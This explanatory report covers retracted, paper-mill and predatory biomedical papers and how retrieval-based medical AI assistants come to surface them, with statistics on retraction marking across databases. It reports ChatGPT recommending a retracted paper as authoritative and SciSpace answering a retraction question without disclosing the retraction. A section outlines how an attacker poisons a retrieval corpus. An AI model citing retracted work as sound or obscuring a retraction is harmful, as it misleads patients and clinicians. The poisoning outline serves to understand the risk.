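# Retracted, paper-mill and predatory publications in the literature that medical AI assistants search

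## What are these publications, and how does a medical assistant come to read them?

Medical AI assistants answer health questions by searching biomedical papers and summarising what they find. These assistants include general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, research tools such as Consensus, Elicit and SciSpace, and OpenEvidence, a service for health professionals. Some of the papers they can find are unreliable. Journals have retracted some, businesses fabricated others for sale, and others appeared in journals that do little or no peer review. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) describe asking ChatGPT for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a receptor on immune cells, regulates the immune response. ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper from the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* as the "one authoritative citation" to use, but the journal had retracted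 it in July 2024.

A single query cannot show how often this happens. McIntosh and Agrawal also do not report whether ChatGPT ran a search or answered from model memory, meaning what a language model can state from its training alone. Either route can lead to a retracted paper. Developers of medical assistants use search to tie answers to published evidence, and the results depend on what the literature contains.

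### Retractions, paper mills and predatory journals

A retraction is a journal's formal statement that readers should no longer rely on a published article. The usual definition comes from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a set of recommendations from the US standards body NISO, quotes COPE's definition, which covers articles so flawed that "their findings and conclusions cannot be relied upon". The flaws may come from honest error, naïve mistakes or research misconduct.

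The journal announces its decision in a retraction notice, a separate publication that usually gives the reason. The original article normally stays online. In *Scientific Misconduct*, part of its recommendations to journals, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) asks that retracted articles remain public and be clearly labelled on the abstract, the full text and the PDF. Publishers remove the full text only in rare cases, such as a court order or a danger to public health, and NISO expects the article's database record to remain even then.

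Databases mark retracted papers in a form that software can read. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) runs PubMed, the most widely used index of biomedical papers. Under the rules in *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed*, NLM gives a retracted article the publication type "Retracted Publication", gives its notice the type "Retraction Notice", and links the two records. NLM does not distinguish honest error from misconduct, and it files the retraction of a single graph or table as an erratum, so a paper with one discredited figure may carry no retraction mark.

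A retraction mark may not show which parts of a paper are unreliable. For example, an Australian research institute investigated *TIGIT predominantly regulates the immune response via regulatory T cells*, by Kurtulus, Sakuishi and colleagues, and concluded that two figure panels were likely based on data that one author had fabricated or falsified. It judged the data behind a third panel unreliable. The journal retracted the whole article but stated in its notice that nobody had raised issues with the other data. An assistant that cites the paper is therefore citing both data the institute faulted and data nobody has challenged, and a reader can tell them apart only by checking the notice.

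An expression of concern is a weaker warning from an editor that an article may be unreliable. COPE issued new guidance on these in 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, editors should publish one when concerns are substantial and credible but there is too little information to decide on a correction or retraction, or when an investigation will take several months. The journal may later clear, correct or retract the article. Sometimes the matter cannot be resolved, and the expression of concern remains permanently.

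A paper-mill publication is one whose manuscript came from a paper mill, a business that produces fabricated or formulaic manuscripts or sells authorship on papers. COPE (2020) described mills that also submit the manuscript to a journal and sell places on the author list once the journal has accepted it. Mills probably produce manuscripts in bulk by using templates of premade sentences in which only the specialist terms change, according to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. Signs of a paper-mill manuscript include reagents that do not fit the experiment and figures reused from elsewhere. The listed authors may never have worked together.

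In common use, a "predatory journal" is one that charges authors to publish while giving little or none of the peer review it advertises. *Canadian academics' use of predatory journals* quotes a broader, formal definition that an international group agreed in 2019. It covers outlets that "prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship" and that show false information, poor editorial practice, a lack of transparency or aggressive solicitation. This definition does not mention peer review by name, and some scholars reject it. *Checklists to detect potential predatory biomedical journals* reports that the group itself accepted that predatory journals do not all meet every criterion, or meet each to the same degree, so any list of such journals rests partly on judgement.

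These labels describe different things, so one paper can carry several of them, and none establishes whether a finding is true. Bakker, Boughton and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis*, cite studies in which between 22% and 54% of retractions arose from problems with data or methods. The rest had other causes, including plagiarism and ethical breaches, which may leave the results intact. Occasionally a journal has published the wrong version. Estimates of the share due to fraud vary even more widely, and *Can I trust this paper?* gives figures from 20% to 94%, depending on the study. Mass retractions can also include sound work. COPE's chair told Retraction Watch that they sometimes include papers by authors who had no part in the fraud, and the 2025 guidelines recommend offering those authors a fresh review before the retraction notices appear.

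The opposite error, a fabricated paper that has not been retracted, is probably far more common. Mills are suspected of producing more than 400,000 papers over the past 20 years, while only tens of thousands of papers have ever been retracted for any reason. If that estimate is roughly right, most mill papers still appear as ordinary articles. Mills often work with predatory journals to get papers published, as the German-language review *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* notes, but many mill papers appeared in other journals. The publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers after it bought Hindawi, a large publisher of open-access journals.

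Predatory journals contain real research. *Unsolicited solicitations* cites a 2017 estimate that they had published at least 18,000 funded biomedical studies, and notes that they have deceived experienced researchers at prestigious institutions as well as beginners. Funding does not guarantee good work, but publishing a properly run trial in a predatory journal does not make its findings false. The trial has only missed a check that might have caught its mistakes.

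### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Most medical assistants that search the literature use some form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches a collection of documents, called the retrieval corpus, and a language model then writes an answer from the passages found. *Ruling Out to Rule In* (2026) explains that developers adopted the method in medicine to reduce invented answers and to give the model knowledge that its training did not.

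Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, often called chunks, of perhaps a few sentences or paragraphs, and then indexes them. A keyword index records which words occur in which passage. An embedding index stores each passage as a vector, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

When a question arrives, the system scores the passages against it. BM25, the standard keyword method, gives a passage a higher score for containing the question's words, with more weight on rare words and an adjustment for length. An embedding system turns the question into a vector too, and commonly compares it with each passage by cosine similarity:

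similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the vector for the question and p is the vector for the passage. The numerator is their dot product, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The value approaches 1 as the directions of the two vectors get closer. The highest-scoring passages go into the model's prompt alongside the question, and the model generates its answer from that prompt.

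*Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that answers medical examination questions. The researchers computed a vector for every chunk of the corpus in advance, compared each chunk with the question and its answer options, and kept the five most similar. A language model then rewrote those five chunks to cut repetition and irrelevant material, and only the rewritten text, not the rest of the corpus, went into the prompt.

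Other systems may also rephrase the question before searching, or use a second model, called a reranker, to read the question together with each candidate passage and reorder the results. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that embedding search worked best with both additions. These steps are meant to improve relevance, which can be low. *Ruling Out to Rule In* cites work in which as few as 22% of retrieved passages on medical benchmarks were relevant. But relevance depends only on how well a passage matches the question, so a fabricated trial of a drug is still highly relevant to a question about that drug.

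The choice of corpus matters at least as much as the ranking. The *Systematic Study* searched a fixed set of medical textbooks, where a retracted article can appear only if a textbook author relied on it. An assistant meant to provide current research has to search the journal literature directly.

### Where the papers come from

Developers can draw on several large sources, which differ in what they hold and in what a paper must pass to enter.

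| Source | What it holds | How items get in |
|---|---|---|
| MEDLINE | References to articles from more than 5,200 journals | An expert committee reviews each journal |
| PubMed | All of MEDLINE plus other references, mostly with abstracts | Several routes, including deposit in PubMed Central |
| PubMed Central (PMC) | Full text of more than 11 million articles | Publishers, authors and funders deposit them |
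| Preprint servers, such as medRxiv and bioRxiv | Manuscripts that authors post before peer review | Basic screening only |
| Crossref | Identifiers (DOIs) and descriptive data for scholarly works | Publishers register their own works |
| OpenAlex | An open catalogue of works, authors and citations in all fields | Largely automated collection |
| Semantic Scholar | A search engine and citation database from the Allen Institute for AI | Largely automated collection |

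PubMed includes MEDLINE and other references besides, though people often treat the two as the same thing. The committee that selects journals for MEDLINE considers the quality of their scientific content. According to the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), MEDLINE held more than 31 million references at the end of 2023 and PubMed more than 37 million. Some of the additional references were older material or articles still awaiting indexing. Others came through PMC, which accepts manuscripts from researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) under a public-access policy. An NIH-funded study can therefore be listed in PubMed even if it appeared in a journal that the MEDLINE committee never approved, so a PubMed listing is weaker evidence of quality than many readers suppose.

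PubMed Central (PMC) is especially convenient for building a retrieval corpus because it holds full articles in a uniform format, and developers may download certain subsets in bulk for text mining (PubMed Central, *About PMC*). It also contains some preprints. Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar cover far more than medicine and, unlike MEDLINE, do not select journals for quality. Their wider coverage brings in more good work from small journals and poorer countries, but also more predatory and paper-mill publications.

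Some of these services let software check whether a journal has retracted a paper. *Empowering biological knowledgebases* reports that Europe PMC, which mirrors PubMed and PMC and adds preprints from 35 more servers, offers a status monitor that software can query. A developer can often get retraction status, but has to build the check into the assistant.

### Poison without a poisoner

In computer security, poisoning means corrupting the data that a machine-learning system learns from or consults. To poison a RAG system, an attacker plants a document in the retrieval corpus. The document has to rank high enough for a chosen question to be included in the prompt, and its text then has to lead the model to the attacker's answer. Retracted, paper-mill and predatory papers also bring unreliable text into the corpus, but this contamination is unintentional, since nobody put them there to mislead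 an AI system.

If a passage reaches the model with no sign of its status, the system cannot tell a planted falsehood from a retracted finding, or either of them from sound research. Librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, saw this in a small test for MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*. They searched for a breast cancer paper that its journal had retracted in May 2025. PubMed and the publisher's site both displayed the retraction prominently, but SciSpace supplied what appeared to be the original PDF, without a watermark. When the librarians asked its chat function about a retraction, it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper." That was accurate about the text but did not tell them that the paper had been retracted.

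Whether a retracted article looks like a valid one to the model depends on how the developer built the system. Elicit's plain-text version of one retracted article had the word "RETRACTED" throughout the body, so a model reading it would at least have had the warning in its input. Results vary in larger tests too. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) examined nine tools and found that none handled retracted articles correctly every time.

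The comparison with poisoning attacks is otherwise loose. An attacker picks a question and a wrong answer to it, whereas the errors in existing papers fall wherever researchers made mistakes or paper-mill customers wanted publications. Nobody tuned the wording of these papers to rank well in a search engine or to sway a language model. Mills do set out to deceive, but they need to convince editors and reviewers. "Poison" is also too strong a word for some of this material, since a retracted article may contain correct results and a paper in a predatory journal may be entirely correct.

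Paper mills most resemble an attacker in how repetitive their papers are. The papers look alike and often cite one another, so a search may return several that seem to agree, much as it would if somebody had planted a batch. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* describes an analysis of 416 articles retracted in 2022, more than 90% of which came from three Chinese mills. Those articles have public retraction notices that a program can look up, but undetected mill papers and newly planted ones do not.

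## How much of the biomedical literature is unreliable in these ways?

Journals currently retract about two papers for every thousand they publish. In cancer research, a screening tool flagged about one paper in ten as resembling the output of paper mills. These figures differ partly because journals retract papers slowly and rarely, and partly because the tool misclassifies some papers. Figures for predatory journals are the least certain because experts disagree about which journals are predatory.

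### Retracted papers

The main source is the Retraction Watch Database, a public list of retractions in all fields. It held over 64,000 retractions in May 2026, according to Retraction Watch, and over 68,000 in mid-November, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads*. Another database, RetractBASE, is larger. Its *2025 Annual report* attributes 56,951 publications to China, or 50.3% of the database, which implies a total of about 113,000, but that total includes documents other than retracted articles. Of the 222 documents listed under the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, for example, 164 are retracted articles.

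Retractions are a small share of everything published. *Retraction data are still useless* (2026), a commentary from the University of Regensburg, puts the share at 0.02% to 0.04% for the literature as a whole and around 0.2% at today's yearly rate. Biomedicine looks similar. Bradford, in *Rising Retraction Rates* (2026), counted about 28,600 retractions of health and basic life science articles between 2016 and 2025, more than two-fifths of the whole database. PubMed typically added 1 to 1.5 million papers a year in that period, so the rate was two or three retractions per thousand papers.

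Misconduct, which Bradford defines to include fabrication, plagiarism and other ethical violations, accounted for 60% of retractions as of April 2026. Paper mills accounted for about a fifth of biomedical retractions from 2016 to 2025. In *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), the publisher MDPI ranked image or data manipulation third among the reasons for retraction in 2025, at 15%. MDPI saw such cases declining as journals adopted software to catch them.

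Retraction can take many years. The journal that published the TIGIT paper ChatGPT recommended retracted it about nine years later. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, examined 2,213 articles that readers had reported for sharing images with other articles on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. A shared image implies that the studies did not happen as described. More than 90% of these articles had appeared by the end of 2020, but journals had retracted only 34.1% of them by March 2024.

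### Why retraction counts measure clean-up

A rising number of retractions can mean that researchers are producing more bad papers or that journals are removing more of them. The timing of the largest jumps suggests that journals are removing more. Retractions in the health and life sciences reached almost 8,000 in 2023, mainly because Wiley was retracting papers in bulk from the Hindawi journals. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reported that the journal *Bioengineered* retracted 119 papers in October 2026 amid an investigation into suspected paper-mill activity. The journal's retractions climbed after its publisher, Taylor & Francis, stopped accepting new submissions in July 2025.

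Comparing journals that publish on the same subject gives more direct evidence. Richardson and colleagues looked at papers on long noncoding RNAs and on microRNAs in cancer, two areas that paper mills are thought to favour. Some journals had retracted more than 10% of their papers on these subjects, and others almost none. Varying quality of submissions might explain part of the difference, but the researchers thought the lowest rates were far below what they would expect.

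Retraction Watch co-founder Ivan Oransky told Bradford that the trend resembles cancer screening, where a disease seems rare until doctors start testing for it. In written testimony to a US House subcommittee in April 2026, Retraction Watch called the growing retraction rate "a sign of progress" but said that retractions still take too long and happen too rarely.

Retraction rates give some information about how common bad work is. Richardson and colleagues found that correction rates were similar across six closely related topics in RNA biology and gene editing, at between 1.5% and 2.5% of papers. Retraction rates for the same topics ranged from about 0.1% for CRISPR-Cas9 gene editing to a peak of about 4% for microRNAs in cancer. If closer scrutiny alone explained this difference, correction rates should have varied too.

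Not everyone thinks the count matters much. Mark Hanson, an immunologist at the University of Exeter, told Bradford that scientists move on from bad studies and that the volume of new papers is a more pressing problem. He would put notes of concern on fraudulent papers instead of retracting them. But he accepted that labels help newcomers to a field, and many people who ask an AI assistant a medical question are newcomers. *Retraction data are still useless* takes the criticism further, claiming that between 40% and over 80% of the unretracted literature is unreliable. That is far above any estimate for paper mills, so most of the unreliable papers must be ordinary weak research, which this comparison leaves out.

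### Papers that resemble paper-mill output

Estimates of paper-mill output have risen as researchers have looked harder. Chemistry World reported an early estimate by Adam Day, who developed the screening tool Papermill Alarm, that 1% of studies listed in PubMed resembled mill papers. A later estimate for biology and medicine was 3%. Journals receive more suspect manuscripts than they publish. The Publication Plan's *The paper mill problem* (2024) describes a pilot in which Wiley's detection service flagged 10% to 13% of submissions.

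In January 2026, the BMJ published a much larger screening of cancer research, *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paper-mill papers from their titles and abstracts. They trained it on 2,202 retracted cancer papers that Retraction Watch had tagged as paper-mill products and 2,202 papers they presumed genuine, from four leading journals, highly cited Taiwanese research, and institutions in Sweden, Finland and Norway. The model scored each sentence separately and flagged papers based on their average score.

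The researchers then tested the model on papers it had not been trained on. It flagged 87% of the mill papers (its sensitivity) and correctly passed 96% of the presumed genuine ones (its specificity). A second test used 3,094 suspect papers from lists that image-integrity experts compiled, along with 3,100 presumed genuine papers. Sensitivity was again 87%, and specificity was 99%.

The model flagged 261,245 (9.87%) of 2.6 million cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. The flagged share of each year's papers rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. Even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, the model flagged more than 10% of the 2022 papers. It flagged around 10% of the papers from each of the largest publishers, Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley.

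The model flagged 22% of papers on gastric cancer and over 10% in each of cancer biology, treatment and diagnosis, but under 2% in epidemiology, supportive care and health policy. A question about a molecular marker for stomach cancer is therefore much more likely to bring up a flagged paper than one about how to organise a screening service. Scancar and colleagues left out reviews, as well as articles that PubMed classes as clinical trials, so their figure does not cover the studies that treatment decisions rely on most.

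### What a flag proves

A flag means that a paper's title and abstract read like those of retracted mill papers. It does not show that a mill wrote the paper or that the findings are false. Scancar and colleagues list other possible causes, including genuine work that a mill copied, honest authors who imitated mill papers, and model error. They call the result "a statistical screen, not an attribution of misconduct". QUT (2026), the Australian university where one of the authors works, opened its announcement by saying that more than 250,000 papers "may have been produced" by mills, which readers could easily mistake for a count of fakes.

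The proportion of flags that are correct depends on how common mill papers really are:

correct share of flags = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If the true prevalence of mill papers in the literature is 10%, a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 96% mean that about 70% of flags are correct, as Scancar and colleagues calculated. If prevalence is only 3%, the same formula gives 40%, so most flagged papers are not from mills.

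Correcting the flagged share of 9.87% for the model's error rates in the first test gives an estimated true share of about 7%. The error rates in the second test give about 10%. Both estimates assume that the model wrongly flags ordinary cancer papers as rarely as it flagged the presumed genuine ones, which came mostly from elite journals and Nordic institutions. This assumption is the weakest point of the study. If the model wrongly flagged one in ten ordinary papers, false alarms alone could account for nearly all the flags.

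An error rate that high cannot hold everywhere, because the model flagged only 2% of papers from the United States, but the rate could still be high for particular groups. The model flagged 36% of papers whose first author worked in China, and Chinese institutions supplied only about 5% of the presumed genuine papers used for training, all from the four leading journals. Scancar and colleagues argue that a bias against Chinese writing is unlikely, partly because 90% of the mill papers that the model missed also came from China. This is weak reassurance, because a model unaffected by nationality would have missed about the same proportion. Chinese authors wrote 47% of the papers in the combined tests, and half of all the test papers were controls with few Chinese authors, so about 90% of the mill papers must have been Chinese.

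Better support comes from a check on 873 cancer papers in which other researchers had found misidentified cell lines or faulty genetic sequences. The model flagged 72% of them using only titles and abstracts, with no information about the errors. This indicates that the model detects more than a writing style, but it does not confirm that mills wrote the papers, because honest laboratories make such errors too.

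By June 2025, the same body of cancer literature contained 2,270 retracted papers with the paper-mill tag, fewer than one in a thousand of its papers. The model flagged about 115 papers for each of these. Even if four in ten flags are wrong, there are roughly 70 likely mill papers for every one that a journal has retracted as such.

Publishers have responded mainly by pointing to their screening of new submissions. MDPI, for instance, credits the STM Integrity Hub, a shared project that gives publishers tools for checking manuscripts. Oransky and Byrne told Bradford that publishers do not always respond when someone reports a suspect published paper. A BMJ editorial on the cancer study, quoted in HIFA's *BMJ: AI for detecting paper mills*, proposed that journals display their retraction counts beside their impact figures. Because these counts depend on how hard a journal looks for bad papers,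 displaying them could make journals that clean up look worse than those that do nothing.

### How fast the problem is growing

Richardson and colleagues assembled 32,786 suspected mill papers from experts' lists and compared their growth with that of other groups of papers. The yearly rates below follow from the doubling times.

| Group of papers | Doubling time | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
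| Suspected paper-mill papers | 1.5 years | 59% |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 23% |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 21% |
| All papers | 15 years | 5% |

At these rates, suspected mill papers would multiply sixteenfold in six years, while retractions would rise about three and a half times. But the expert lists, like retraction counts, also grow when more people search for such papers. The researchers acknowledge that fraud on this scale may have existed for longer and only recently come to light. The BMJ study, which applied the same test to every year, instead found that flagged cancer papers peaked in 2022 and then declined slightly. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers may have begun to succeed against the mills, that mills may have switched to new templates with the help of AI, or that PubMed had not yet listed all the recent papers.

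Estimates of the total vary widely. According to The New York Times (2025), Amaral, the senior researcher on the PNAS study, and his team believe there may be 100 times as many mill papers as they identified. That would be more than three million, about eight times the estimate of 400,000 over 20 years. The team's estimate comes from a statistical model of how quickly suspicious papers are discovered, so it depends heavily on assumptions about papers that nobody has examined.

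The study has firmer evidence that some of the fraud is organised. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, 45 editors handled 1.3% of all articles but 30.2% of those the journal later retracted. More than half of these editors had also written articles that *PLOS ONE* retracted. One group of them sent most of their own submissions to each other.

### Formulaic papers from real data

Some mass-produced papers use only real data. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests from Americans, and anyone can download the results. The survey has hundreds of variables, so an author can pair almost any exposure with almost any illness and write up whatever is statistically significant.

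In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that link a single factor to a health condition in this way. They found 341 such papers in 147 journals. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

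They used depression to test how well the findings hold up. Twenty-eight papers had each reported a significant link with a different measure, such as muscle mass or vitamin D, and none had allowed for the number of other links that researchers were testing in the same data. Under the usual threshold of p < 0.05, one test in twenty will look significant by chance even if there is no real effect. Suchak and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and adjusts each one:

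adjusted p = p × m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) / rank

Here m is the number of tests, 28, so the sum in brackets is about 3.93. The link with muscle mass had a p-value of 0.008 and a rank of 15, which gives an adjusted value of 0.059, just over the threshold. Fifteen of the 28 findings were no longer significant after the correction. The researchers concede that the choice of 28 is debatable, because nobody knows how many links people tested and never published. Including those would make the correction stricter.

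Many of these papers also repeat one another. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identified 411 NHANES papers that covered the same exposure and outcome as another paper. Their number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Three exposure-outcome pairs had six papers each. Because all six papers on a pair use the same survey, they are not independent confirmations.

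Neither study shows that paper mills wrote these articles. Suchak and colleagues warn that the method suits mills, but a small group of real researchers with a standard script could produce the same pattern. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, describe the papers as formulaic and low in value, which is not an accusation of fraud. Journals have little reason to retract a paper whose data are genuine and whose only fault is weak statistics, so most of these articles will probably never appear in a retraction count.

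### Predatory journals and who decides

The best-known count of articles in predatory journals is more than a decade old. In *'Predatory' open access*, Shen and Björk (2015) sampled 613 journals from a list of over 11,000 and counted the articles on their websites. They estimated that output grew from 53,000 articles in 2010 to 420,000 in 2014. These figures cover all subjects, so they cannot be compared directly with PubMed's yearly total.

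Newer counts are narrower. *Analyzing the citation impact of predatory journals in the health sciences* covers 25 medical journals from a single publisher, which published 3,671 articles in total. Output peaked at 544 articles in 2016 and fell to 298 in 2022, but a decline at one publisher does not mean that predatory publishing as a whole is shrinking. Most of the journals advertised a false impact factor or a similar invented score. This practice is widespread. A December headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) put the number of journals with dubious impact factors at 20,000, though not all of those are necessarily predatory.

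All such counts depend on somebody's list of predatory publishers. Shen and Björk used the one that Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, kept on his blog until he took it down in January 2017. Critics objected that one person was deciding the reputation of thousands of journals, and that his criteria counted against small open-access publishers in poorer countries, whose websites and English might be poor even when their reviewing was honest. Beall's defenders could reply that nobody else was warning authors at the time. Shen and Björk complained that predatory publishers had given open access in general undeserved bad publicity.

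Beall's list is also hard to test in studies that use it to choose their journals. *Potential predatory and legitimate biomedical journals* compared 93 journals from the list with 99 open-access journals from PubMed Central and 100 subscription journals. Such a comparison can describe how listed journals differ from others, but it cannot show whether Beall listed the right ones.

The alternative is to trust the large indexes, which assess journals before admitting them and can remove them later. Richardson and colleagues found a business called ARDA that guaranteed its customers publication in named journals. Of the 188 journals it had advertised since 2018, Scopus covered 106, Web of Science covered 51, and MEDLINE covered two. Some of these journals published articles far outside their subject, such as one about roasting hazelnuts in a journal on HIV care. Scopus later removed a third of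 the ARDA journals it had covered in 2020, compared with 0.5% of its journals overall, and ARDA replaced the lost journals with others. Scopus and Web of Science each drop about a hundred journals a year, while roughly ten times as many publish suspected mill papers.

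## Why do these papers stay in databases and AI datasets after they are exposed?

A retraction changes only the journal's own records. Databases, repositories and AI datasets may already hold copies of the paper, and the people who maintain each one have to find out about the retraction and update their copy separately. Some do this reliably, but others never do. Most paper-mill articles and articles in predatory journals have not been retracted, so they remain as ordinary entries.

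### A retraction in September 2026

A recent case shows what information has to reach databases and AI datasets. In April 2026, the journal *Cureus* published *Small Language Models for Developing Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Khalpey, King and Abraham, 2026), a review of 35 studies on whether small language models can handle hospital tasks such as triage, record-keeping and managing medicines. The review concluded that small models are good enough for most of these tasks.

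The table of included studies names authors for only ten of the 35. The other 25 rows have labels such as "Study 12 [Placeholder]", but still give detailed results. Study 12 is listed as a randomised trial with 180 patients, in which a model cut the time to triage by 34%, but the review states elsewhere that it found no randomised trials. Some of the named rows look wrong too. One describes a survey of 340 clinicians, but the same paper appears in the reference list as a systematic review.

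*Cureus* retracted the article on 9 September after a reader raised concerns, according to the notice, *Retraction* (2026), which also carries the names of Khalpey, King and Abraham. The journal found that the 25 studies did not match any identifiable published source, and the authors could not identify them either. The authors accepted these findings but wanted to correct the review instead of retracting it.

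The retraction notice is a separate document with its own DOI, and its text identifies the review only by title. Copies of the review downloaded between April and September show no sign of the retraction. Software that collects both documents has to detect that one retracts the other.

### Why journals mark papers instead of deleting them

Deleting a retracted article would hide it from readers of any papers that cite it, who need to see what those papers relied on. It would also leave every downloaded copy in place while removing the page where its owner could find a warning. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes computing research, keeps removed works in an archive that outsiders cannot see. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, argues that ACM should at least make the archive's records public, so that researchers can see how much it has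 corrected and update their citations.

Journals also reverse some retractions. Oppenlaender counted 98 reinstated articles, 86 of them published by Elsevier, among roughly 46,000 retractions. A database can simply remove a retraction mark, but it would have to find and restore a deleted article. The drawback of marking is that the full text stays searchable, so readers and software depend on the mark reaching them.

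### What publishers should do, and what they do

Under NISO's 2024 recommendations, known as CREC, a publisher that retracts an article should add "RETRACTED:" to its title. The colon distinguishes the label from a title that begins with the same word, such as "Retracted Teeth". The publisher should also watermark the PDF, print the retraction date on the first page and in a running header, and link the article and the retraction notice to each other. It should record the retraction in the file's embedded metadata, the descriptive data that software reads, and notify aggregators, which are services that collect records from many publishers.

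CREC lists 23 metadata fields for the retracted article and 20 for the notice, with eight in each list marked essential. The fields fit into formats that publishers already use, so nobody has to adopt a new system. But every part of CREC is voluntary, and NISO asks publishers to update their older retractions only where possible. A year after CREC was approved, Bakker (2025), who co-chaired the group that wrote it, reported in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* that a standing committee was still working to promote adoption.

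Publishers often left retracted articles unmarked. A 2024 study of retracted public health papers, included in Bakker's presentation, found no retraction mark on 13% of web pages and 57% of PDFs. Other studies give different figures for PDFs. *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article*, a 2021 test of 150 retracted articles, found a label on 88% of them, according to a summary in *Continued use of retracted papers*. Bakker and colleagues noted in their 2023 overview that only 39% of retracted articles in emergency medicine had a watermark. The studies covered different fields and publishers and used different tests, since a watermark is a stricter requirement than a label of any kind.

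Unmarked PDFs matter because the PDF is the version people save and share. NISO mentions that some publishers hide the web version of a retracted article but leave the PDF available. If the public health figures are typical, this practice hides the version that is more likely to carry a warning.

Even a prominent notice may explain little about why a paper was retracted. *Retractions of publications in radiomics* (Demircioğlu, 2025) examined 20 retracted papers on the computer analysis of medical scans. For 11 of them, the publisher used a standard text that did not make clear whether the authors, the reviewers or the editors were at fault. Publishers sometimes have legal reasons for this. NISO points out that a publisher may need an institution's consent to mention a misconduct finding, and that when the reason is missing, people and software may wrongly conclude that there was no such finding.

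Expressions of concern are even easier to miss. Publishers generally do not change the article's title or watermark the PDF, so a saved copy of a paper under investigation looks like any other paper.

### How databases record a retraction

Publishers are supposed to register retractions with Crossref, the agency that handles DOIs, but many did not. Science Editor (2024) reported that publishers had registered just under 14,000 by September 2023, when the Retraction Watch Database already held more than 36,000. Crossref acquired that database the same month to fill what it called "critical gaps" in its coverage. Crossref now supplies the data through its programming interface and as a regularly updated file, so developers can check a list of DOIs against it without paying or asking permission.

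Crossref's metadata and Retraction Watch's data still do not match. Tesseract Academy's *Science has no Shepard's* (2026), a study by a consultancy, compared them in August 2026 and found 80,705 articles marked as retracted in at least one. Of these, 72% were marked in both, 20,458 only in Crossref's metadata, and 1,798 only in Retraction Watch. Crossref serves Retraction Watch's data through the same interface as its own, so part of the agreement may come from counting the same entries twice.

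Small errors can hide a retraction from software. In about a quarter of the Crossref entries, the publisher registered the notice under the article's own DOI, so the notice has no separate record. In one entry, the publisher typed the status as "retration". A program that filters for the correct spelling would miss this retraction, though a person would notice it because the article's title begins with "RETRACTED".

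A retraction mark can also disappear. A dataset by Si, Salami and Schneider, listed with *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (2023), contains DOIs that Crossref marked as retracted in April 2023 but not in July 2024. Crossref may have removed some of these marks to correct errors. The same researchers checked 925 DOIs and found that 661 were retraction notices that Crossref had wrongly recorded as retracted papers.

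PubMed identifies retracted articles much more reliably than most databases. *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article* looked up its 150 retracted articles in six databases. Ovid MEDLINE, which also searches the MEDLINE records, had the same results as PubMed and is left out of the table.

| Database | Retracted articles it covered | Labelled as retracted |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 150 | 150 (100%) |
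| Web of Science | 138 | 82 (59%) |
| Scopus | 146 | 73 (50%) |
| PsycINFO | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| CINAHL | 23 | 0 |

PubMed also linked 147 of the 150 articles to their notices. The low score for CINAHL, a nursing database, came from one supplier's version of it. All these databases may have improved since 2021.

Larger comparisons have found the same inconsistency. In *Assessing the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources*, Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected 49,924 DOIs from Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science. Only 3% were marked as retracted in all four. That figure exaggerates the inconsistency, because a database cannot mark an article it does not cover, but Scopus had no retraction mark on 32% of the articles it did cover. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* extended the comparison to 11 databases and 85,392 items,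 and found low agreement even after allowing for differences in coverage.

OpenAlex, the open catalogue, flags nearly all retracted papers, but it also flags most retraction notices as if they were retracted papers. Tesseract Academy looked up 20,779 retracted papers there and found only 22 without a flag. About 95% of retraction notices were flagged too. An assistant that drops everything with the flag would remove nearly all the retracted papers, but also most of the notices that explain why they were retracted. If a copy of a retracted paper then got in from another source, the assistant might no longer have the notice showing that it was retracted.

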